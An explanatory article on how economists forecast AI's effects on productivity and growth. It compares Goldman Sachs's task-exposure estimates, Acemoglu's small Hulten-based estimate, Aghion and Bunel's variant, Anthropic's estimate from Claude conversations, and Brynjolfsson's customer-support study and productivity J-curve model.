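# How economists forecast the spread and economic effects of AI, and why they disagree

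## What is being forecast, and Goldman Sachs's large estimate of 2023

Since 2023 economists have tried to forecast how much generative AI, software that produces text, images and code on request, will add to what an economy can produce. Their answers for the United States range from less than 1 percent over ten years to 15 percent or more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts. In the lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5 points, and the highest forecast, 30 points, comes from a model in which machines take over most tasks within two decades. The forecasts differ partly because economists disagree and partly because they are not all forecasting the same quantity.

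### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, which rises when technology improves or workers get more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital together, so its growth is the part of output growth that added labor and capital do not explain. If a bakery buys a second oven and its bakers make more bread per hour, its labor productivity rises. Its TFP rises only if output grows faster than its combined use of labor and ovens.

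A forecast of TFP is usually smaller than a forecast of labor productivity for the same technology, because firms respond to better technology by investing more, which raises labor productivity but not TFP. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, which they translate into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity growth.

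Annual and cumulative figures are even easier to confuse. Suppose productivity stands at 100 and grows by 1.5 percent a year, reaching about 116 after ten years. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points per year, growth doubles to 3 percent and productivity reaches 134, about 16 percent higher than without AI. If AI adds 1.5 percent in total over the ten years, productivity reaches just under 118. Goldman's forecast is annual. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, made a cumulative forecast that also features the number 1.5, so the effect it predicts is about a tenth of Goldman's.

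Three further terms describe how AI comes into use. Task exposure is the share of work tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Adoption is the use of AI by a firm or worker, though surveys differ on how much use counts. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through the economy over time, including how intensively people use the technology. A law firm has exposed tasks if AI could draft its contracts, and it adopts AI when its lawyers use it to draft them. Neil Thompson of MIT said on a 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast that to get from exposure to adoption, the system needs access to the right information, which may include private records, and has to be worth its cost.

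General-equilibrium effects appear only after prices, wages, demand and the allocation of workers have adjusted across the whole economy. According to Cunningham's summary, the OECD economists add two such effects to the direct gain in each sector. One is that other sectors benefit from cheaper inputs. The other is that sectors where productivity hardly grows can become a larger share of GDP, which lowers average productivity growth.

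Whether economists should forecast a large effect from AI depends partly on whether it is a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a technology that spreads widely, leads to significant follow-on inventions and keeps improving at its core. Such technologies add to productivity growth for many years, and Goldman's economists used two of them, the electric motor and the personal computer, as models for AI.

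### From work activities to a quarter of all work

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman published their estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* on 26 March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani wrote the analysis, which starts from O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up more than 900 occupations. O*NET sorts work into 39 activities and grades difficulty on a seven-point scale.

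The authors drew on earlier studies of likely uses to judge that generative AI could take on 13 of the 39 activities, including getting information, analyzing data, scheduling and administration. They assumed it could manage tasks up to difficulty 4. In administration, filling in a small business's tax forms is rated 4, and serving as benefits director of a large computer sales firm is rated 6. They averaged across each occupation's essential tasks, weighted by importance and complexity, to estimate the share of the workload that AI could replace. They assumed AI could automate none of the work in occupations that involve much physical labor or time outdoors.

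Weighted by employment, these shares come to about one-fourth of current US work. Office and administrative support has the highest exposure, at 46 percent, followed by legal work at 44 percent, while construction has 6 percent. Roughly two-thirds of occupations have some exposure. The national share ranged from about 15 to 35 percent under different assumptions about how difficult a task AI could handle and whether it could work together with robots. All of these figures measure task exposure, regardless of whether a firm would find the automation worth paying for.

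### From exposure to productivity

Hatzius and colleagues next sorted jobs by exposure to AI. They assumed AI would replace the worker where it could do at least half of the job's weighted tasks, assist the worker where it could do 10 to 49 percent, and have no effect below 10 percent. On these assumptions, AI displaces 7 percent of US workers, assists 63 percent and leaves 30 percent unaffected. They introduced the 50 percent threshold "for illustration", but used the resulting 7 percent in their productivity estimate.

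The estimated gain has three parts. Assisted workers produce more because they spend at least some of the time they save on more work. Firms save the labor of the workers they displace. Most displaced workers then find new jobs, which Goldman Sachs assumes are only slightly less productive than their old ones.

An imaginary economy of 100 workers, each making one unit, shows how the second and third parts fit together. If AI takes over the work of seven people, the economy still makes 100 units with 93 workers, so output per worker rises by 7.5 percent. If the seven then find jobs in which each makes 0.9 units, total output rises to 106.3 units. Output per worker is then 6.3 percent above its starting point, slightly lower than before the seven returned to work.

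Most of the estimated gain comes from the assisted workers, since the estimate falls only from 1.5 points a year to about 1.2 if no workers are displaced. Goldman Sachs based the size of their gain on five academic studies of firms that had adopted earlier forms of AI. Productivity per worker in those firms grew 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year faster, with a median of 2.6. This is weak evidence for a figure covering 63 percent of American workers. Goldman Sachs acknowledged that generative AI differs enough from earlier forms to make the results hard to extrapolate, and firms that adopt a technology early are likely to be those that gain most from it.

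The Goldman Sachs economists had a longer record to draw on for re-employment. David Autor and coauthors found that 60 percent of US workers today are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the Goldman Sachs economists also cited Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's finding that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles. They accepted that AI could therefore reduce the demand for labor at first, even while it raised productivity.

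### The results and the scenarios

Together, the parts add just under 1.5 percentage points per year to US labor productivity growth for ten years. Growth had recently averaged about 1.5 percent, so this would roughly double it. Goldman Sachs called the estimate "admittedly quite large and highly uncertain" and varied one assumption at a time to see how much the estimate changed.

| Assumption | Addition to annual US labor productivity growth (percentage points) |
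|---|---|
| AI manages only much easier tasks (difficulty 2) | 0.3 |
| Gains arrive over 30 years | 0.5 |
| Gains arrive over 20 years | 0.7 |
| AI slightly less capable than in the baseline | 0.8 |
| No workers displaced | about 1.2 |
| Baseline | 1.5 |
| AI slightly more capable than in the baseline | 2.4 |
| Many more workers displaced | 2.4 |
| AI manages much harder tasks (difficulty 6) | 2.9 |

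Slower adoption spreads the same eventual gain over more years, which cuts the annual figure to about half over 20 years and a third over 30. AI's capability affects the result more than anything else. Between the baseline and the most capable AI, the share of work exposed to automation rises only from 25 to 27 percent, but the productivity gain nearly doubles. Presumably, when AI can do harder tasks, many more jobs cross the 50 percent line and count as displaced rather than assisted. If so, the upper scenarios depend heavily on the choice of 50 percent as the cutoff.

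The best-known number in the report is a 7 percent rise in annual global GDP, worth almost $7 trillion. Hatzius and colleagues extended the US analysis to other countries according to their mix of industries and got an average boost of 1.4 percentage points a year over ten years. They wrote that applying this boost to the countries they cover implies the 7 percent rise, but did not explain the calculation. Ten years at 1.4 points would compound to about 15 percent, roughly twice as much. A later Goldman Sachs article on the same research gives a long-run gain in world GDP of "as much as 15%", provided that displaced workers find new jobs and capital grows to match.

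### When the ten years begin

The 1.5 points a year apply to a ten-year period that starts around the time roughly half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Goldman did not say when that would be, so the figure is not a forecast for 2023 to 2033. Other economists have sometimes left out the condition about adoption. In 2024, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed an extra 1.5 points a year "for the next decade" and cited Goldman among their sources.

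The rule comes from the electric motor, which Goldman Sachs dates to about 1890, and the personal computer, which it dates to 1981. Goldman Sachs wrote that in both cases a productivity boom began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when about half of US businesses had the technology, and that annual labor productivity growth was then around 1.5 percentage points higher for ten years. Its estimate of the effect of AI is also around 1.5 points a year.

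The rule is based on only two episodes, and they fit it loosely. In another Goldman Sachs study, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang dated the two booms to 1919–1929 and 1996–2005, so they began 29 years after 1890 and 15 years after 1981. The same waits after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the start of an AI boom anywhere between 2037 and 2051. Hatzius and colleagues saw reason to hope for faster adoption this time, since anyone can use the new tools in ordinary language and ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. But they considered AI's timing and capability too uncertain to include the estimate in Goldman's baseline economic forecasts.

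### How Goldman has revised the forecast

Seven months later, Goldman's economists included AI in their forecast of US GDP growth, adding 0.1 percentage points for 2027 and rising to 0.4 points for 2034, Anstey (2023) reported for Bloomberg. If the addition grows by the same amount each year, US GDP in 2034 would be about 2 percent higher than without AI.

That is far below the roughly 15 percent implied by the 2023 estimate, and slow adoption explains only part of the difference. Briggs and Kodnani gave two other reasons in the Goldman Sachs article. Their growth forecasts already assumed continuing technical progress, much of it from information technology, so adding the whole AI effect would count some of that progress twice. TFP growth also tends to slow as countries develop, so part of AI's contribution offsets that slowdown.

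The bank has also published larger ten-year figures. In June 2024 Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, reported that Briggs expected AI to raise US productivity by 9 percent and GDP by 6.1 percent over the next decade. Acemoglu, who counted only the tasks that firms could profitably automate in that time, expected 0.5 and 0.9 percent. In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong still expected the uplift to begin in 2027 and continue until the late 2030s.

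Since then, Goldman has mostly given the total productivity gain without saying when it would arrive. In Goldman's *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), Briggs and Dong estimated that generative AI would raise labor productivity by around 15 percent "when fully adopted" and displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, with a range of 3 to 14 percent. In June 2026, Briggs kept the 15 percent estimate but raised the displacement figure to about 9 percent, or 15 million people over ten years. He expected new jobs to absorb these workers, and the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any given year.

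Goldman's displacement figure is higher because the bank changed its method, not because it now thinks AI is more powerful. It used to work from the number of people unemployed at a given time, and it now works from the flow of workers out of their jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). In the past, each 1 percent of productivity gained from technology has added 0.5 to 0.6 percent to job destruction over the following two years. At the higher rate, a 15 percent productivity gain would add 9 percent.

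Briggs revisited the subject in a note of 22 October 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. He again assumed a 15 percent gain and estimated that up to 9 percent of workers would be displaced, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3 percent. He added that the losses may come in bursts, because companies have tended to automate routine jobs during recessions.

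Goldman has kept its 15 percent estimate for three and a half years, while AI models improved rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 scenarios, in which AI that could manage tasks of difficulty 6 would nearly double the gain. Either Goldman's economists still regard difficulty 4 as a fair limit on what AI can do in ordinary workplaces, or they now think something other than capability determines the size of the gain.

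Goldman's work on the personal computer points toward the second answer. In July 2026 its economist Elsie Peng compared industries that had invested different amounts in computing, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. She found a modest drag on productivity for the first four years, no statistically significant gain until after year eight, and a peak gain of about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve. If 2022 corresponds to 1981, the gains from AI would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034, later than Goldman's 2027 but much sooner than under the 20-year rule. Each dollar spent on hardware had required at least $1.70 of other spending, on software, data systems and reorganizing work. The industries that gained most had invested the most in redesigning how they worked.

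Peng's result casts doubt on using adoption by half of businesses as the starting point, since a firm can count as an adopter long before it has reorganized anything. The United States has not reached that threshold in any case. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0 percent of US establishments use AI, according to the latest Census Bureau survey. *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (Goldman Sachs, September 2026) puts AI's net contribution to measured US GDP growth at about 0.1 percentage points.

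## Acemoglu's small estimate, and what separates it from the large ones

Goldman Sachs estimated how much work AI could do and assumed that firms would eventually have AI do it. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated how much of that work firms could profitably give to AI within ten years, and how much they would save. He concluded that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.06 percentage points per year. The paper appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

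### The task model and Hulten's theorem

In Acemoglu's model, the economy makes a single final good by completing a series of tasks. Workers or capital, including software, can perform each task. AI can raise productivity in four ways: by taking over tasks from workers, by helping workers with the tasks they keep, by making machines more productive at tasks they already perform (he calls this the deepening of automation), and by creating new tasks. His estimate covers the first two.

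Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate how gains in single tasks affect the whole economy. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate productivity by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and its costs fall by 10 percent, aggregate productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

Some bookkeepers will then move to other work, but under the theorem an economist can leave their moves out of the calculation. In a competitive market, firms hire until the last worker in each activity adds only as much value as that worker costs. An hour of work is then worth about the same in bookkeeping as in sales, so shifting a few hours from one to the other barely changes total output, and the gain is the value of the hours saved. Where markets are not competitive, for instance when licensing rules keep people out of better-paid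 work, moving workers can add to the gain or reduce it.

The theorem is also less reliable when the technological change is large. Suppose a task accounts for 20 percent of costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. Productivity rises by about 2 percent, however easily firms can substitute that task for others. If AI makes the task 90 percent cheaper, the gain depends heavily on how easily firms can substitute. Productivity rises by 22 percent if firms need every task in fixed proportions, by 58 percent if the task's share of spending stays constant, and by about 105 percent if firms can readily switch to the cheaper task (an elasticity of substitution of 1.5). The theorem works well for Acemoglu's own inputs, in which AI affects under 5 percent of tasks and cuts their cost by about a seventh, but it is less accurate for forecasts that assume much larger savings.

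### The calculation

The estimate is the product of four numbers:

Exposed share of tasks × share of those worth automating × labor cost saving × labor share of costs = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Acemoglu calculated the exposed share from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and coauthors, who used GPT-4 to help rate how much of each task AI could perform. He averaged the ratings by occupation, weighted each occupation by its share of US wages, and got 20 percent. The ratings do not indicate when AI will do this work or how much money it will save.

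Acemoglu took the share of exposed tasks worth automating from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and coauthors. They estimated that firms could profitably use it for 23 percent of the tasks exposed to it. Acemoglu applied that figure to all kinds of AI, a step he admits is not innocuous, and concluded that 4.6 percent of all tasks would be profitable to automate. Other kinds of AI could have very different costs from computer vision. A factory may need a vision system built around its own products and cameras, while an office can subscribe to a language model that thousands of other offices also use.

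The 27 percent labor cost saving is the average from two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a gain of 40 percent in professional writing, and Erik Brynjolfsson and coauthors found 14 percent in customer support. Acemoglu left out a study by Sida Peng and coauthors that found 56 percent for programmers. In the Goldman report by Nathan and Grimberg, he explained that the programmers had written simple HTML routines, for which the AI tool had been trained extensively, and that he did not expect such savings in more open-ended work.

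Labor is only part of a task's cost, so Acemoglu multiplied the 27 percent saving by the labor share of 0.535 to get an overall saving of 14.4 percent. Multiplying that by 4.6 percent gives 0.66 percent. When he added the Peng study, or allowed for further falls in the cost of AI chips, the result rose only to around 0.9 percent.

The effect on GDP is larger because it includes added investment. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the ten years. If firms invest as much as they did in response to earlier automation technologies, it rises by about 1.4 to 1.56 percent. Acemoglu does not count this extra GDP as a benefit, because people consume less to fund the investment.

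He then argued that even 0.66 percent was probably too high. The studies of cost savings covered easy-to-learn tasks, such as resetting a password, where success is clear and depends on few circumstances. In harder tasks, such as choosing a legal strategy, success depends heavily on context and may have no objective measure, so AI has to learn mostly from what people did in similar situations. Acemoglu estimated that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and assumed that AI cuts costs by only a quarter as much in the rest. This lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain by about a fifth, to 0.53 percent for TFP and 0.90 percent for GDP. He called these assumptions speculative. He also noted that the gain could be smaller still because of the productivity J-curve, in which reorganizing holds productivity down at first.

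### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity by more than the savings he counts, but he doubts that AI developers are trying to create them. He also expects some new tasks to do harm, such as making deepfakes and manipulative advertising or carrying out cyberattacks. To show how such tasks could raise GDP while making people worse off, he used a study of Instagram and TikTok in which many users would have preferred that nobody had the apps. The apps brought in about $53 per user per month and reduced welfare by the equivalent of $19. At that ratio, AI could add 2 percent to GDP and leave people worse off by 0.72 percent of their consumption. This example does not justify setting the value of useful new tasks at zero.

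He left out deeper automation because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that he dismissed this channel without good evidence. Its examples include better search results from the same computing budget, and cheap cameras with AI replacing expensive quality-control machinery.

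Another difficulty is that machines keep improving at the tasks they have already taken over. The economists Jones and Tonetti show that when automation is gradual, firms switch a task to machines when workers and machines cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year across the sectors they studied. Acemoglu's inputs imply that the labor in the affected tasks costs about 2.5 percent of GDP. If machines took over that work at an even pace and then improved 3 points a year faster than workers, they would add roughly 0.4 percent to productivity by the tenth year, which is more than half of Acemoglu's total.

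Acemoglu also excluded faster scientific progress because he thought large advances of this kind were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. He told Nathan and Grimberg that AI could revolutionize science over 20 to 30 years, with people still in charge. He said he disagreed with other forecasters more about timing than about what the technology could ultimately do.

### The same formula with larger inputs

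Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence for each input differently. Their main estimate is 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth per year, about ten times his. The last column of the table shows how the ten-year gain grows as their inputs replace his, one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
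| Starting point | | | 0.66% |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | about 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | about 4.3% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | about 6.4% |
| Labor share | 0.535 | 0.57 | about 6.8% |

The change in exposure has the largest effect, tripling the result, but it has the weakest support. The 60 percent figure comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require and did not measure shares of GDP. Aghion and Bunel also cite two studies that rated tasks directly and found 18.5 and 19.9 percent.

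Their case is stronger on the share of tasks worth automating. Svanberg's 23 percent is based on what computer vision costs now, so using it for the next ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and coauthors also modeled falling costs, and Aghion and Bunel read those projections as giving about 50 percent after ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, the recent trend for computing, and about 80 percent if costs halve every year. Changing only this input from 23 to 50 percent would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.4 percent, well above the 0.9 percent he got when he allowed for cheaper chips.

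The other two changes are smaller. Aghion and Bunel included the programming study that Acemoglu rejected, and for customer support they used the gain of about 25 percent seen after several months, while he used 14 percent. They took their labor share of 0.57 from Acemoglu, although his published figures work out to 0.535.

The formula gives between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year when every input ranges from the lowest to the highest value Aghion and Bunel considered plausible. The low end matches Acemoglu's estimate and the high end approaches Goldman's, although Goldman forecast labor productivity. Aghion and Bunel thought 0.68 might be too low because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas. They also thought it might be too high because a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep competitors out.

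### Goldman's reply

Briggs answered Acemoglu in June 2024, in the report by Nathan and Grimberg. He first converted Goldman's forecast to Acemoglu's measure, because Goldman's 15 percent was for labor productivity and Acemoglu's 0.53 percent was for TFP. He multiplied the 15 percent by labor's share of output, 62 percent, and got a TFP gain of 9.2 percent, which left a gap of 8.7 percentage points to explain.

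Briggs attributed about 4.6 points of the gap to the share of tasks AI would take on, which Goldman put at 25 percent and Acemoglu at 4.6 percent. Nearly all of this came from Acemoglu counting only tasks worth automating, because the two started from similar levels of exposure. Another 2.4 points came from workers moving to other jobs and from new tasks being created, which brought the total to just over 80 percent of the gap. The remaining 1.7 points came from larger cost savings and from extra output by workers who keep their jobs.

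The 2.4 points are the hardest part to assess. Acemoglu's method already assumes that workers whose time AI saves will produce something of about equal value elsewhere, so finding them new jobs should add little. Part of the difference may come from a larger cost saving. In Goldman's model, a firm saves all of a displaced worker's labor, whereas in Acemoglu's it saves 27 percent of the labor in an affected task. The rest depends on new tasks and products, for which Briggs relied on a historical study by Autor and coauthors. It implies that new occupations account for more than 85 percent of US job growth since 1940. Acemoglu had already responded to this evidence in his interview, saying that such effects were "not a law of nature" and depended on which technologies people chose to develop.

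The two were closer on timing. Briggs was "very sympathetic" to the argument that automating many exposed tasks is not cost-effective today, and might not be within ten years. He expected costs to fall eventually, as they have for most new technologies, and thought that an AI application would cost very little to run once it was built. His 9.2 percent estimate is for an economy that has fully adopted AI, while Acemoglu's 0.53 percent is for the next decade. Those estimates differ about seventeenfold, but their GDP forecasts for 2034, 6.1 and 0.9 percent, differ about sevenfold.

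### An estimate from the use of Claude

Forecasters in 2024 had to take their cost savings from a handful of studies. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to measure these savings across the economy in *Estimating productivity gains*. The company's researchers had Claude examine 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken a person about 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI saved about 80 percent of that time. The researchers then weighted the savings by the time workers spend on each task and each occupation's share of wages, counting the savings as zero for tasks that did not appear in the data. The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth per year for ten years, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth.

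*AI Economics* (2026) compares the two calculations and puts Anthropic's result at roughly 16 times Acemoglu's, although both use the same accounting framework. Most of the gap comes from the size of the saving. Anthropic's method converts an 80 percent time saving into a productivity gain about six times as large as Acemoglu's 27 percent. Anthropic's total also implies that AI speeds up around 11 percent of work, a little over twice Acemoglu's 4.6 percent.

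The 80 percent is much higher than the savings found in controlled trials. Anthropic lists trials with time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some in which AI slowed people down. Claude has no record of the time users spend checking or correcting its work after a conversation ends, and people tend to bring it the tasks it does well. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates tracked the actual times almost as well as developers' own forecasts, but software is only one kind of work. The calculation also assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years. However, the assumption that AI models will not improve over those years makes the estimate lower.

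Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in its January report on how people use Claude. Discounting each task's saving by how often Claude succeeded at it, as judged by Claude, reduced the gain to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year. The researchers also tested what happens when tasks within a job depend on one another. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, which limits the gain. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the gain fell to 0.7 to 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 with the discount for failures as well. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no discount, it rose to 2.2 to 2.6 points. At savings of 80 percent, the result depends heavily on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for these tasks. Even the lowest figure is equivalent to nearly 0.4 points of TFP a year, more than five times Acemoglu's estimate.

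### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's estimate, like Goldman's 15 percent, has changed little. In June 2026 he still expected TFP to rise by about 0.55 percent over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that in April he had rejected predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI that widespread automation would arrive within a few years.

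He gave his reasons in a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. He wrote that AI's gains had not yet appeared in productivity statistics, and that several studies had found no significant rise in productivity at firms that adopted it. His main example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which recognized words with 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers gained almost nothing from it over the next twenty years, which he blamed on corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. He thinks AI is in a similar position today, with impressive models but few good applications.

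In the essay, Acemoglu expects that within ten years AI will be able to replace less than 5 percent of work entirely. His similar figure from 2024, 4.6 percent, also included tasks in which AI only helps a worker. If the new figure covers only full replacement, AI could affect a considerably larger share of work, and the productivity gain could also be considerably larger.

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, which Gans (2026) collected with his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. The first was whether AI companies are creating superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". Acemoglu leans toward the second because he thinks that real intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings, and that the methods companies use to give models impressive abilities may not produce it. He was writing mainly about safety, but the point also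 bears on his forecast. If models do well in tests but poorly in the varied conditions of ordinary workplaces, the share of tasks worth automating could stay low even as models improve and become cheaper.

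## Brynjolfsson's case for gains that are large, late and partly unmeasured

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, expects large gains from AI that will reach the national figures only after a delay. He also argues that official statistics miss part of what firms build in the meantime. His evidence that the gains can be large comes mainly from a study of one workplace. He bases his claims about the delay and the missing output on a model of how economies absorb general-purpose technologies.

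### A gain of 15 percent in one workplace

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large company that sells software to small businesses. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from American business owners by online chat. The company gave some of them an assistant based on one of OpenAI's GPT models and trained further on past support chats, including those of the company's best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore it, and on average they followed 38 percent of its suggestions.

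The main measure was the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour. With the assistant, this rose by 0.30 from an average of 1.97, a gain of 15.2 percent. Agents finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Less skilled and newer agents gained the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer ratings, and found a gain of 36 percent in the lowest fifth and none in the highest. Agents with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year saw no gain. The quality of the best agents' work declined slightly, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them or led them to take the easier option. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than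 six.

The figures differ slightly from those in the working paper of the same title (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). It covered 5,179 agents and reported a gain of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices. Acemoglu used the 14 percent figure.

The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and managers chose which agents received it and when. The choice was not random. Agents who got the assistant resolved 2.0 problems per hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. To account for such differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in performance with the change among agents without the assistant in the same months. This removes any fixed difference between agents, and it lowered the estimated gain from 23.9 to 15.2 percent. The estimate would still overstate the effect if managers had favored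 agents who were about to improve anyway.

Two checks make that less likely. The researchers first relied on the date an agent's team started using the assistant, which individual performance should affect less. The estimated gain was then larger, 0.55 problems per hour. The company had also run a pilot with about 50 agents, half chosen at random to get the assistant. The researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared 22 of the chosen agents with other colleagues and found similar gains. A large positive effect at this company is well supported, though its exact size is less certain.

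Customer support also suits AI unusually well, because companies keep records of past conversations and the same problems recur. Even there, results vary. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved problems, and disrupted the work of the best agents.

The American company's gains appeared in the first month, after agents took a three-hour training session. The study is therefore evidence that gains can be large, but not that they come late. To argue that they come late, Brynjolfsson relies on cases in which a firm has to change how it works before it benefits from a technology.

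### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modeled how a new technology affects productivity statistics when it requires intangible capital, such as redesigned processes and staff training. Firms have to divert workers and equipment to build this capital. Statisticians would count a new office building as output, but when a firm reorganizes a department they usually count only the cost, so measured productivity is too low. Later, when the reorganization helps the firm produce more, they count the extra output but not the intangible capital that helped to produce it, so measured productivity is too high.

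A hypothetical firm starts with 100 workers as its only input, each making one unit a year. In year 1, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. The redesign is worth the ten units they would otherwise have made. In year 2, all 100 return to production and make 105 units, three of which are the redesign's contribution as a capital input.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
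|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| Value of redesign work, which statistics omit | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Input from the redesign, which statistics omit | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | about 102 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 1 and rises by almost 17 percent in year 2, while true productivity is flat and then rises by about 2 percent. Most of the measured gain in year 2 is a recovery from the drop in year 1, when investment went uncounted.

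In a lecture on the model, Syverson (2022) reduced the relationship to one line:

True TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of intangible investment − growth of capital)

In symbols, this is g\* = (1 − η)g + η(i − k), where η is intangible investment's share of total output, including the unmeasured part. The formula assumes that intangible capital grows as fast as ordinary capital, and that statisticians treat all income not paid to workers as income from ordinary capital.

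Suppose intangible investment is 5 percent of total output, capital grows by 3 percent a year and measured TFP grows by 1 percent. If intangible investment grows by 23 percent a year, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (23 − 3), or 1.95 percent, almost twice the measured rate. If intangible investment later stops growing, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (0 − 3), or 0.8 percent, and the measured rate is slightly too high. The error depends on how fast intangible investment is growing as well as on its share of output.

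### How large the errors have been

To apply the model to earlier technologies, the economists inferred from stock prices how much intangible capital firms had built alongside each technology. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment cost, the difference may reflect intangible capital. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and others had found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value. Syverson and his coauthors used $10, which implies $9 of intangible capital for each dollar of hardware and software.

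On this basis, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US TFP was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed. For 2016, Syverson gave separate corrections of 12.4 percent for software and 3.7 percent for hardware. By then, hardware had entered the later phase, in which measured growth is too high, but it was less clear whether software had.

These corrections are large in total but modest per year. The hardware error built up over almost fifty years, and if both errors had accumulated evenly over that time, correcting them would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The corrections are also uncertain. The $12 estimate has a standard error of $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. Stock prices can also be high because a company faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and neither adds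 to what the company can produce.

The model's corrections are not large for every technology. The same method implies about one dollar of intangible capital for each dollar spent on research and development, but firms have invested in research at a steady rate for decades, so the errors in measuring outputs and inputs nearly cancel. The model also does not explain away the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004, which is even larger with the corrections.

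Syverson made a rough calculation for AI in Australia, where companies were expected to spend $1.9 billion on it in 2022. If each of those dollars came with five dollars of investment that official statistics missed, actual GDP was 0.4 percent higher than the official figure. He thought AI investment before 2020 had probably been too small to affect national statistics.

### A test in American factories

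McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in individual manufacturing businesses. Brynjolfsson is a coauthor, so this is not an independent test of his theory. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The survey defined AI as systems that learn about their environment and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

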